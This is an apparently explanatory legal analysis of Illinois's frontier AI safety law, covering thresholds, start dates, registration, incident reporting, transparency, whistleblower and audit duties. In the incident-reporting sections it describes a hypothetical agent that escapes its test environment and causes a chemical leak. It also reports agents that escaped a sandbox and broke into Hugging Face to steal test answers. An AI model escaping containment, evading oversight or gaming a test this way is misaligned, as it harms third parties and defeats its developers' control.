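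Critics reply that revenue has little to do with danger. *More on SB 53* argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer just because "a lean startup trained it". Built In's *Will California's New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* raises the concern that lightly regulated startups will experiment recklessly as computing power becomes easier to get. California's legislators partly conceded the point in SB 53's findings, which say that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

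The gap is most serious for a lab with plenty of money and no product, like the one in the second case. Such a lab may use its model mainly inside the company, for example to write code or do AI research. The Act's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would be most informative for this kind of lab, but only large developers have to send them. The state might first hear of a problem from an employee, or from an incident report after the harm has happened.

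Another objection is that one extra dollar of revenue brings all the heavier duties at once. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes a worry that firms will arrange their operations to stay below the threshold. The affiliate rule stops a company from doing this by splitting in two, but a lab could still delay sales or change how it records cloud revenue. This is probably a minor problem, because a lab growing even half as fast as Anthropic would spend only a few months near $500 million in revenue, and few companies would turn down customers to avoid an audit.

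The test may also discourage large companies outside the AI industry from training their own models. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would count as a large developer from its first frontier training run, though the article says almost all of them will license a model instead because building one is so expensive.

A spending test would cover most of the rich labs that the Illinois revenue test misses because they have no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A lab with $5 billion and no sales would qualify as soon as it planned to spend more than a fifth of its money in one year, while a small startup would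 stay exempt. Because the test includes planned spending, it would also avoid the year's delay in the Illinois test. However, companies would have to decide which research counts, and a lab that spent $900 million would not be covered. Illinois could keep its revenue test and add the spending test as a second way to qualify, which would cover both the companies that can most easily afford an audit and those that spend the most on building powerful models.

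## Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028?

Most of the Act's duties start on 1 January 2027. Only the safety framework and annual audit duties start on 1 January 2028, and both apply only to large frontier developers. Some law firms give 2028 for other duties too, and one gives it for the whole law, but the enacted text does not support either claim.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under Section 99, so a duty starts that day unless its own section sets another date. Section 10(a) sets another date for the framework, and Section 10(d) sets one for the audit. Section 15(g) gives the Agency until 1 January 2029 to produce its first annual report. The date for registration in Section 18(a) is also 1 January 2027.

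### Start dates for each duty

| Duty | Who owes it | Section | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | 10(c)(1) | 1 January 2027 |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large developers | 10(c)(2) | 1 January 2027, if the developer has a framework |
| Send the Agency summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | 10(e) | 1 January 2027 |
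| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 10(f) | 1 January 2027 |
| Make no such statements about following the framework | Large developers | 10(f) | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15(c) | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | Large developers | 18 | 1 January 2027 |
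| Let safety staff report dangers, and tell them their rights | All frontier developers | 20(a)–(d) | 1 January 2027 |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large developers | 20(e) | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | 10(a) | **1 January 2028** |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | 10(d) | **1 January 2028**, or 90 days after first becoming large, if later |
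| Publish the redacted audit report and send it to the state | Large developers | 10(d)(4) | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| Set up the reporting channels | The Agency | 15(a)–(b) | 1 January 2027, with no deadline |
| Produce the first annual report | The Agency | 15(g) | By 1 January 2029 |

A developer may have nothing to file on 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. For example, a model released in December 2026 needs no transparency report until the developer releases a substantially modified version. Summaries of internal risks are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The first would be due around 1 April 2027 if the three months are counted from the effective date.

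Some duties can also apply to incidents and contracts from before 2027. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. A developer that learns on 5 January 2027 about an incident in December 2026 should probably report it, although the developer could argue that the Act does not apply to earlier events. The whistleblower section forbids developers from enforcing certain gag clauses as well as writing new ones, so it also affects contracts that employees signed before 2027.

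Large developers must register from 1 January 2027 using a form that the Agency prescribes on its website, but the Act does not require the Agency to publish the form before then. If the form is late, developers cannot comply on the first day. The Agency is unlikely to fine them for its own delay, because it must give notice and hold a hearing before it can impose the penalty of $1,000 a day. A delay in setting up the channel for reporting incidents would matter less, because Section 15(c) lists what a report must contain and developers could write to both offices directly.

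### How the 2028 dates entered the bill

The bill's history supports the same reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (11 May 2026) was the first version of the bill to address AI. It set no separate start date for the framework and started the audits on 1 January 2027, so both duties would have begun with the rest of the Act.

Senator Edly-Allen replaced that text eight days later with another document of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 19 May. It delayed the framework and audit duties to 1 January 2028 and the Agency's first report from 2028 to 2029. It left the Act's effective date, set in Section 99, at 1 January 2027 and gave no separate start date for transparency reports, incident reports or whistleblower protections. The enacted law has the same dates.

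*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments that week followed requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not identify which of them wanted the delay. It also reports that the amendments "extend the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028", which is right for the framework and the audit but wrong for the Act as a whole. This error may have contributed to the later confusion.

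### Where the law firms disagree

The law firm Wilson Sonsini's account, in its alert of 17 July, is the closest to the text of the law. It has most provisions starting in 2027 and the framework and audit duties starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster also applies the 2028 date only to those two duties. Latham & Watkins's comparison table gives 2027 for the disclosure statement and 2028 for the framework and audit, but leaves it unclear when the other duties start.

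Davis Wright Tremaine is unclear about when transparency and incident reports start. The firm's key takeaways list registration and whistleblower duties under 2027 and the framework and audit under 2028. A later sentence opens with the 2028 date and then lists the framework, transparency reports, incident reports and the disclosure statement. The date cannot apply to the whole list, because the firm has already put the disclosure statement in 2027. It probably applies only to the framework, the first item.

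McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, may contain a similar slip. Its overview puts "transparency reporting" in 2028, but its detailed discussion gives that date only for the audit and for the framework described under the heading "Transparency". It gives no date for the transparency reports themselves.

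Shumaker's table departs further from the text by putting transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections in 2028, leaving only the disclosure statement and the ban on false statements in 2027. The 2028 date that opens Section 10, titled "Frontier AI framework", could be read to cover the transparency reports, which are in the same section. But Section 10(d) repeats that date for the audit, which would be unnecessary if the opening words governed the whole section. That reading also doesn't explain Shumaker's table, because it would delay the ban on false statements, which is in Section 10 too, and would not delay incident reporting or whistleblower protections, which are in Sections 15 and 20.

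For a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, all duties start in 2027. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the date the law goes into effect, which is entirely wrong for these developers, although it later connects that date to the audit and states the 90-day rule correctly. The 2028 date makes some practical sense for the largest companies, because Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need little new spending for more than a year.

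Other summaries make the opposite mistake. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) gives only the 2027 date, which suggests that the framework and audit start then too. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the 2028 date for the audit but no date for the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dates both correctly but says in its introduction that "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028, so a reader could overlook those that begin earlier.

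The riskier mistake is expecting incident reporting to start in 2028, because a company could then miss a 72-hour deadline in 2027, and a large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that wrongly expects an audit in 2027 spends money a year early.

### Risk summaries before the framework is due

One 2027 duty is hard to apply because it relies on a frontier AI framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. When a large developer deploys a new model, its transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under that framework, along with their results. The law sets no separate start date for this duty, so it starts in 2027.

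The mismatch comes from the amendment of 19 May. The framework and the summaries started together in the earlier text, but Edly-Allen's replacement text delayed the framework and left the wording on summaries unchanged.

There are at least three ways to read the result:

- Large developers owe no summaries until 2028, because Illinois does not yet require the framework on which the summaries depend.
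- Large developers owe summaries in 2027 if they already have a framework, whatever their reason for writing it.
- Every large developer owes summaries in 2027, and must therefore adopt a framework in time to produce them.

The last reading would cancel the delay that legislators deliberately added. The reading that depends on an existing framework fits the text best. Section 5 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The definition is not limited to documents that Illinois requires, so a framework that a company wrote for California qualifies. The case for waiting until 2028 is that the phrase "the requirements of the frontier AI framework", which also appears in the duty to summarise, may refer only to a framework written under Section 10(a). That argument is reasonable, but it adds a condition to the definition.

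The choice should affect few companies. California has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' comparison. Both states use essentially the same thresholds as Illinois, so a large developer without a framework in 2027 is probably either outside both states' reach or already breaking their laws. A company that has a framework should include the summaries, which take little extra work once it has done the assessments.

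Under the same reading, Section 10(b), which requires a yearly review of the framework, would apply to a California framework in 2027. This would add almost nothing, because the California and New York laws already require an annual review, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The quarterly summaries of internal risks do not have this problem, because Section 10(e) covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and does not mention the framework. A developer that has made such an assessment must summarise it for the Agency in 2027, but one that has made none appears to have nothing to send.

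### Can Illinois enforce a California framework in 2027?

Suppose a large developer published a framework for California in 2026 and promised to have outsiders test every new model before release. In June 2027 it releases a model without those tests. California can act under its own law, but it is less clear whether the Illinois Attorney General can.

Section 25(a) lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Section 25 takes effect in 2027 and, like the definition, does not require the framework to be written for Illinois. Read literally, Section 25(a) covers the skipped tests. The rest of the list slightly supports this reading, because the item on frameworks, unlike those on audits, incidents and false statements, does not refer to a section that creates the duty.

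The better argument is that the penalty cannot apply before the duty does. Section 10(a) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but only from 2028. If Illinois could penalise a company in 2027 for breaking its framework, companies that had written one early would be worse off than those that had none. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly when their scope is unclear. A case based only on the skipped tests would therefore probably fail.

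The result changes if the company misdescribes what it did. From 2027, Section 10(f) forbids materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework. If the company falsely states in its transparency report for the June model that outsiders tested the model as promised in its framework, the Attorney General could sue. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

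Section 10(f) applies less clearly to a promise that a company published in 2026 and left on its website. The section forbids a developer to "make" a false statement, and the company could argue that it made this one before the Act took effect. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the company repeated the promise in 2027, for example in a new edition of the framework.

### The 90-day rule for audits

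The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer "first qualifies" as large, whichever is later. The 90-day rule therefore gives extra time only to developers that become large after 3 October 2027. For companies that are already large when the Act takes effect, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the duty starts on 1 January 2028.

Revenue growth can make a developer large only on 1 January, but a company that already has the revenue becomes large on the day it starts training its first frontier model. The rule works as follows in each case:

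- A retailer with $2 billion in annual sales starts its first frontier training run on 15 November 2027. It becomes large that day, and its audit duty starts on 13 February 2028.
- A lab that already trains frontier models passes $500 million in annual revenue for the first time in 2028. It becomes large on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts on 1 April 2029.

The 90 days are a grace period, but Greenberg Traurig describes them as a deadline, saying the rule requires an auditor "within 90 days" of becoming large. Under the text, the retailer has no audit duties before 13 February, whereas Greenberg Traurig's version would require it to hire an auditor by then.

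The word "first" probably means that each company gets the 90 days only once. Suppose a developer is large in 2027, falls below the threshold for 2028 and becomes large again on 1 January 2029. It first qualified in 2027, so its audit duty would resume that day with no new grace period.

The framework requirement has no grace period. The retailer must publish its framework on 1 January 2028, 47 days after it starts training. The lab must have its framework in place on 1 January 2029, its first day as a large developer, so it would have to write it during 2028, while its sales were still approaching the threshold. A company with enough revenue that begins its first frontier run in June 2028 needs a framework the day training starts. Registration has no grace period either, so a company that trains in Illinois would need to file its disclosure statement by the same day.

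Treating the audit differently makes some sense because an auditor needs a framework to examine, and the 90 days give a new large developer time to put its framework into practice. The developer can also use that time to find an auditor, which may be difficult at first. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both audit experience and AI safety expertise.

### When the first audit must be finished

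From 1 January 2028, a large developer must "annually retain" an independent third party to perform an audit. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit. The only later deadline is for publication, 30 days after the developer receives the report.

A developer could therefore argue that it complies by hiring an auditor at any time in 2028. If it hired one in December and received the report in June 2029, the public might not see the results until July 2029, a year and a half after the duty began. The Attorney General could reply that an annual duty requires a completed audit for each year, and Section 25 penalises a developer for failing to have an audit performed, not just for failing to hire an auditor. But the text gives no date on which an unfinished first audit becomes a violation.

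SB 315 does not define the period that an audit must cover. The auditor examines compliance with all of Section 10, which includes the transparency reports and internal-risk summaries that developers owe from 2027. The first audit could cover 2027 or begin with the framework in 2028. Developers and auditors will have to settle this in their contracts unless the state gives guidance.

The missing deadline also means the Agency might have to write its first annual report, due by 1 January 2029, before it has received any audits. The report should still cover two years of incidents, since incident reporting starts in 2027.

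### Changes since the signing

No amendment to these dates, and no Agency guidance on them, had come to light by early December 2026. The General Assembly could have changed the dates in its November veto session, so developers should check the current statute before relying on any timetable written before then, including the law firms' July alerts.

The Illinois framework and audit duties scheduled for 2028 might also never begin if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act before then and overrode the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Shumaker describes it as setting a uniform national standard with its own risk-management frameworks and independent audits.

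## What do the registration, reporting and whistleblower duties require?

Most of the duties that begin in 2027 call for short documents. A large developer registers by naming its owners and contacts, an incident report can be three sentences long, and a smaller developer's transparency report need not mention safety. Large developers could include more in their summaries of the risks from internal use, but they submit those to the state in confidence.

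### Registration

A large frontier developer registers by filing a disclosure statement with the Agency. Section 18 requires the statement to include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in Illinois;
- a list of its major owners;
- names and contact details for three people, the first of whom must handle inquiries from the Agency and other government bodies.

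Nothing on this list concerns the developer's models or how much compute it used to train them, although the Agency may ask for more.

A privately held developer's ownership list must include everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the company, or has done so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is someone who has the benefit of the shares, even if someone else holds them in name. A publicly traded developer must list only those who own 50% or more when it files. The Act doesn't explain the difference, but federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a public company's voting shares to disclose their stakes.

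Anthropic, now publicly traded, does not have to list Amazon or Google, whose stakes are far below 50%. It is less clear whether Anthropic must list the founders' company, which has most of the votes but no matching share of the profits. That depends on whether an "interest" includes voting power.

A private lab with a public parent seems to fall under both the rule for private companies and the rule for public companies. Suppose a listed company owns 70% of a lab and two founders own 15% each. The private-company rule would put the founders on the list, while the public-company rule would require listing only the parent. New York's registration section, as published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording and the same overlap.

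A developer must renew its statement every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or if anything it reported materially changes. Selling a 6% stake in a private lab would probably be a material change, because it would add a name to the list. The Act does not specify how many days the developer has to file the new statement.

Under Section 18, the Agency charges each large developer a fee equal to its "pro rata share" of the estimated cost of administering the Act for the current year and any shortfall from earlier years. The Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If administration costs $2 million and four developers register, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If the Agency used revenue instead, a developer with 60% of the group's combined revenue would pay $1.2 million. The Agency also can't work out the first year's shares until it knows roughly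 how many companies will register.

The Agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. The list will show only that a company has registered, although Illinois Senate Republicans describe it as a list of "compliant" developers. If a company is missing, the public will not know whether it has ignored the law or isn't covered by it.

### Has the Agency opened registration?

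No announcement of an Illinois form, fee or reporting portal had surfaced by early December 2026, less than a month before registration begins. The Agency may have posted something on its website without announcing it, so developers should check there first.

New York was further ahead, having opened an online registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

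Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a brief from a company that sells technology to governments, predicts that the Agency will need new infrastructure to handle the volume of technical information it receives. That volume may be small at first, since only a handful of companies are likely to register. A lack of expertise may be the harder problem, because the Agency mainly handles emergencies and homeland security.

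### Reporting a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, and the Act makes no exception for weekends. The 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which may be weeks after the incident itself. The developer can't wait until it is certain or until its lawyers agree that the event meets the definition.

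The Act also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so the reporting period may begin before senior managers find out.

The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Agency must also ask, through its reporting channel, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

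When a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a fire department. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the 72-hour window as shrinking to 24 hours, which suggests a single, faster report. Morrison Foerster treats the urgent notice as separate, and the law's text supports that reading because the developer must still report to the Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours.

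### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent that runs on an unreleased frontier model and can take actions on computers by itself.

| Time | Events and deadlines |
|---|---|
| Friday 5 March 2027, 02:00 | The agent escapes its test environment and enters the control system of a chemical plant near Joliet, Illinois. It causes a gas leak that injures two workers. The developer knows nothing, so no clock is running. |
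| Friday, 09:00 | The developer's security staff find that the agent has escaped, but not where it went. The 72-hour clock has probably not started. |
| Friday, 15:00 | The plant's operator phones to say that two workers are in hospital and that the commands behind the leak came from the developer's network. **The 72-hour clock starts.** |
| Friday, 18:00 | Engineers find that the agent still has access to the plant and could cause a larger leak. **The 24-hour clock starts.** |
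| Saturday, 18:00 | Deadline for warning an appropriate authority. |
| Monday 8 March, 15:00 | Deadline for reporting to the Agency and the Attorney General. |
| Wednesday 10 March | Engineers work out how the agent escaped. The developer may amend its report. |

Whether the clock has started is most debatable at 09:00. The escape may already be a loss of control, but a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the staff know of no injury. If they had also seen news of the leak and a record of the agent connecting to the plant, the Attorney General could argue that the clock started at 09:00.

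A developer that waited for its engineers to finish on Wednesday would miss both deadlines. It should call the local fire department as soon as it knows the danger is continuing, rather than wait for the urgent deadline.

### Serious events that need no report

A developer does not have to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody, even if it believes a foreign government has the model. If someone later uses the stolen copy to injure a person, the developer could have to report the theft once it learns of the injury. That might be years later, when the state could do little about the theft. Capitol News Illinois's statement that developers must report "any incidents that could cause harm" is therefore too broad.

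The deception category requires no injury but may be almost as narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. Agents built on the models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

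Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that Illinois, California and New York law might not require a report of such an event. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and all of its conditions are open to dispute:

- **Deception against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but public accounts do not establish that they tried to hide it.
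- **No evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED reports that California's law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack caused no injuries and limited financial harm. The best counter-argument is that the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two kinds of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk lists.

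California, which uses the same definition as Illinois, took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had itself disclosed the attack, later asked the state to toughen its law.

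California's reading does not bind Illinois. In September, Attorney General Raoul, who will receive the Illinois reports, and 25 other attorneys general cited the attack as a reason for Congress to regulate AI. His office said in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) that the agents' actions would probably have been criminal if a human had carried them out. The seriousness of the attack doesn't make it reportable under the Act.

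Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They argue that a government will usually hear about a mass-casualty event anyway and has more to learn from near misses. A broader definition of a reportable event would produce more reports, some of them trivial, so they suggest longer deadlines for less urgent events.

They also object to how little a report must contain. A date and a brief summary of the Hugging Face attack would not reveal how secure the test environment was or how quickly OpenAI noticed the escape. A short report makes sense within the first 72 hours, when a developer may know little, but making the follow-up optional is harder to justify.

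### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
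- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could fit these seven items on one page, and none of them requires a safety test. Carahsoft's list also includes the model's capabilities, but the Act's list does not.

Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their frontier AI framework. In a useful summary, a developer might explain that it tested whether the model could help a novice make a nerve agent, that the model scored below the developer's danger threshold, and that an outside laboratory ran half the tests. The Act sets no minimum level of detail, so a much vaguer summary might also comply.

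The summaries must be machine-readable, meaning that software can process them, so that outsiders can check the developer's claims more easily. The Act does not specify a format. A structured data file would qualify, a scanned page probably would not, and an ordinary web page is borderline.

A developer can include all this information in a system card or model card, a longer document that many labs already publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and limitations. Under Section 10(c)(4), such a card satisfies the paragraphs on the seven basic items and the summaries, but the provision does not mention the separate paragraph on machine-readable format. A lab that publishes its card as a PDF would be safer if it also posted the summaries as a data file.

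Crowell & Moring points out that the Act doesn't define a "substantial" modification. From 2028, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a change is substantial, so each company will largely set its own test. Smaller developers have no guidance, but they should at least publish a new report whenever a change makes one of the seven items wrong, such as when a text model gains the ability to produce images. A change could also be substantial without affecting any of those items, for example if further training made the model much better at hacking.

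A developer may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may also withhold what another law requires it to keep private. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

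Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. They do not have to produce a transparency report at that stage. Section 10(e) partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Agency, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Section 10(e) does not delay this requirement, although Carahsoft says it starts in 2028.

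A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Agency and the Attorney General in writing. Morrison Foerster describes this schedule as one the Agency agrees to. The text is less clear, because the wording about the Agency's agreement follows "written updates, as appropriate" and may apply only to the updates. The California provision that Cal OES quotes is almost identical but doesn't mention agreement, so Illinois legislators seem to have wanted the Agency to have some say.

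The duty covers only assessments that a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has an incentive to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. The problem should shrink in 2028, when each large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use.

The Agency and the Attorney General must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Section 15(e) lets the two offices share incident reports with the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit sharing in this way. They argue that assessments of internal use may contain the earliest evidence of a national security threat, which the federal government is better equipped to handle. However, developers may write more frankly for a small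 audience, and a leaked summary could help an attacker.

### False or misleading statements

Section 10(f) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not misrepresent how they follow their frameworks. The ban applies beyond official documents, so a developer could break it in a blog post or an interview. It also seems to cover exaggeration, such as a startup falsely telling investors that its model could design a biological weapon.

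The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive says a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. If careful tests supported the claim but missed an unusual way of prompting the model, the exception should apply. If nobody had run any tests, the statement would probably not be reasonable, even if the executive sincerely believed it.

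The ban also applies to what a developer says about events it does not have to report. If hackers copy a company's model weights, the company can stay silent, but it would take a serious legal risk by announcing that the weights had never left its systems.

The good-faith exception applies only to Section 10(f), so a developer that files false ownership information cannot rely on it. Clark Hill, a law firm, mentions the exception directly after the penalties for registration failures, which could suggest that it covers them too.

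### Whistleblower protection

Section 20 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a salesperson. Crowell & Moring says the protection also covers contractors and affiliates, but the Act refers only to employees, so a contractor would have to persuade a court that they were an employee in practice.

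A frontier developer must not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the Act or a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in specific and substantial danger. A covered employee could therefore disclose that a transparency report was missing even if the model was harmless.

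Section 20 protects a covered employee's disclosures to the Agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety researchers. Covered employees can also report through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a notice in every workplace, give an equivalent notice to new staff and send one periodically to remote workers. Or they can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure everyone acknowledges it.

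Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is easier to show than the reasonable cause required for protection under Section 20(a). The developer must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It will need something like a numbered online mailbox to do that without learning who the employee is. Anonymity may still be hard to preserve if only four or five people knew about the problem.

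The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. The exception does not mention accused managers below that level.

Section 90 of the Act protects employees outside the safety team by amending the Illinois Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI law. The new clause does not specify whom the employee must tell, although the Whistleblower Act's main clauses do. An employee who took evidence of a violation to a newspaper could therefore argue that the clause protects them, even though Section 20 would not. The clause is less certain to protect an employee who is honestly mistaken, because it refers to disclosing a "violation", while the main clauses protect employees who believe in good faith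 that one has occurred.

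## What do the safety framework and the annual audit require?

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The Act lists ten topics the framework must address, but the developer decides what to do about each one. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the other rules in Section 10. The audit does not test whether models are safe, so a developer could pass even if one of its models is dangerous.

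### The ten topics

A developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests models against them. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Finally, it must cover the risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

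Two other topics are which safeguards the developer applies based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where untrained people succeed in making a known pathogen much more often with the model than with a search engine. Its safeguard might be a filter that blocks requests for help making the pathogen, and its review might require a committee to approve each release.

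The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The weights requirement appears to cover a model such as Claude even after its launch, because customers use it over the internet and never receive the weights.

The last three topics concern the framework itself. The developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, when it updates the framework, and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the framework.

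For every topic, the Act requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" that topic. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement on third parties by writing that it uses outside evaluators only when its own staff lack the expertise. Latham & Watkins describes the equivalent wording in the California and New York laws as a policy commitment that the developer defines for itself.

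### Thresholds that the developer sets and must then obey

The Act sets no capability thresholds of its own. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's similar law, explains this approach. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed early rules could lock in bad policies. California therefore lets the companies design their own practices and has government bodies verify their claims, and Illinois adds a private auditor.

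From 2028, the developer must keep to the thresholds and commitments it sets in its safety framework. If it says in the framework that it will have an outside test done, skipping that test breaks the law, even though the Act itself does not require one.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a matter of judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that part of the report with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a framework required extra safeguards at such a threshold, whether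 the developer had broken the law would depend on how a disagreement like this was resolved.

A developer can also change its thresholds. It must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such changes already happen. For example, the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

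The Act does not forbid a developer to loosen a threshold, and the developer has 30 days to publish the change. For example, a developer could raise a threshold on 1 March 2028, release a model on 2 March that would have failed the old one, and publish the change on 31 March. It would meet the publication deadline, but for the 29 days after the release, the public would be reading a framework that the developer no longer followed. The Attorney General could argue that Section 10(a) requires the developer to follow the framework on its website, so the old threshold still applied on 2 March. That argument fits the text well, because the same sentence requires the developer to comply with the framework and to publish it. A cautious developer would therefore publish the change before releasing the model.

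The justification doesn't have to be good, but it must be honest, because a materially false one could violate the ban on misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The developer chooses its own auditor, and the Agency has no power to approve or reject the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore bring in outside specialists, but one that had never worked with such people would have trouble showing the required experience.

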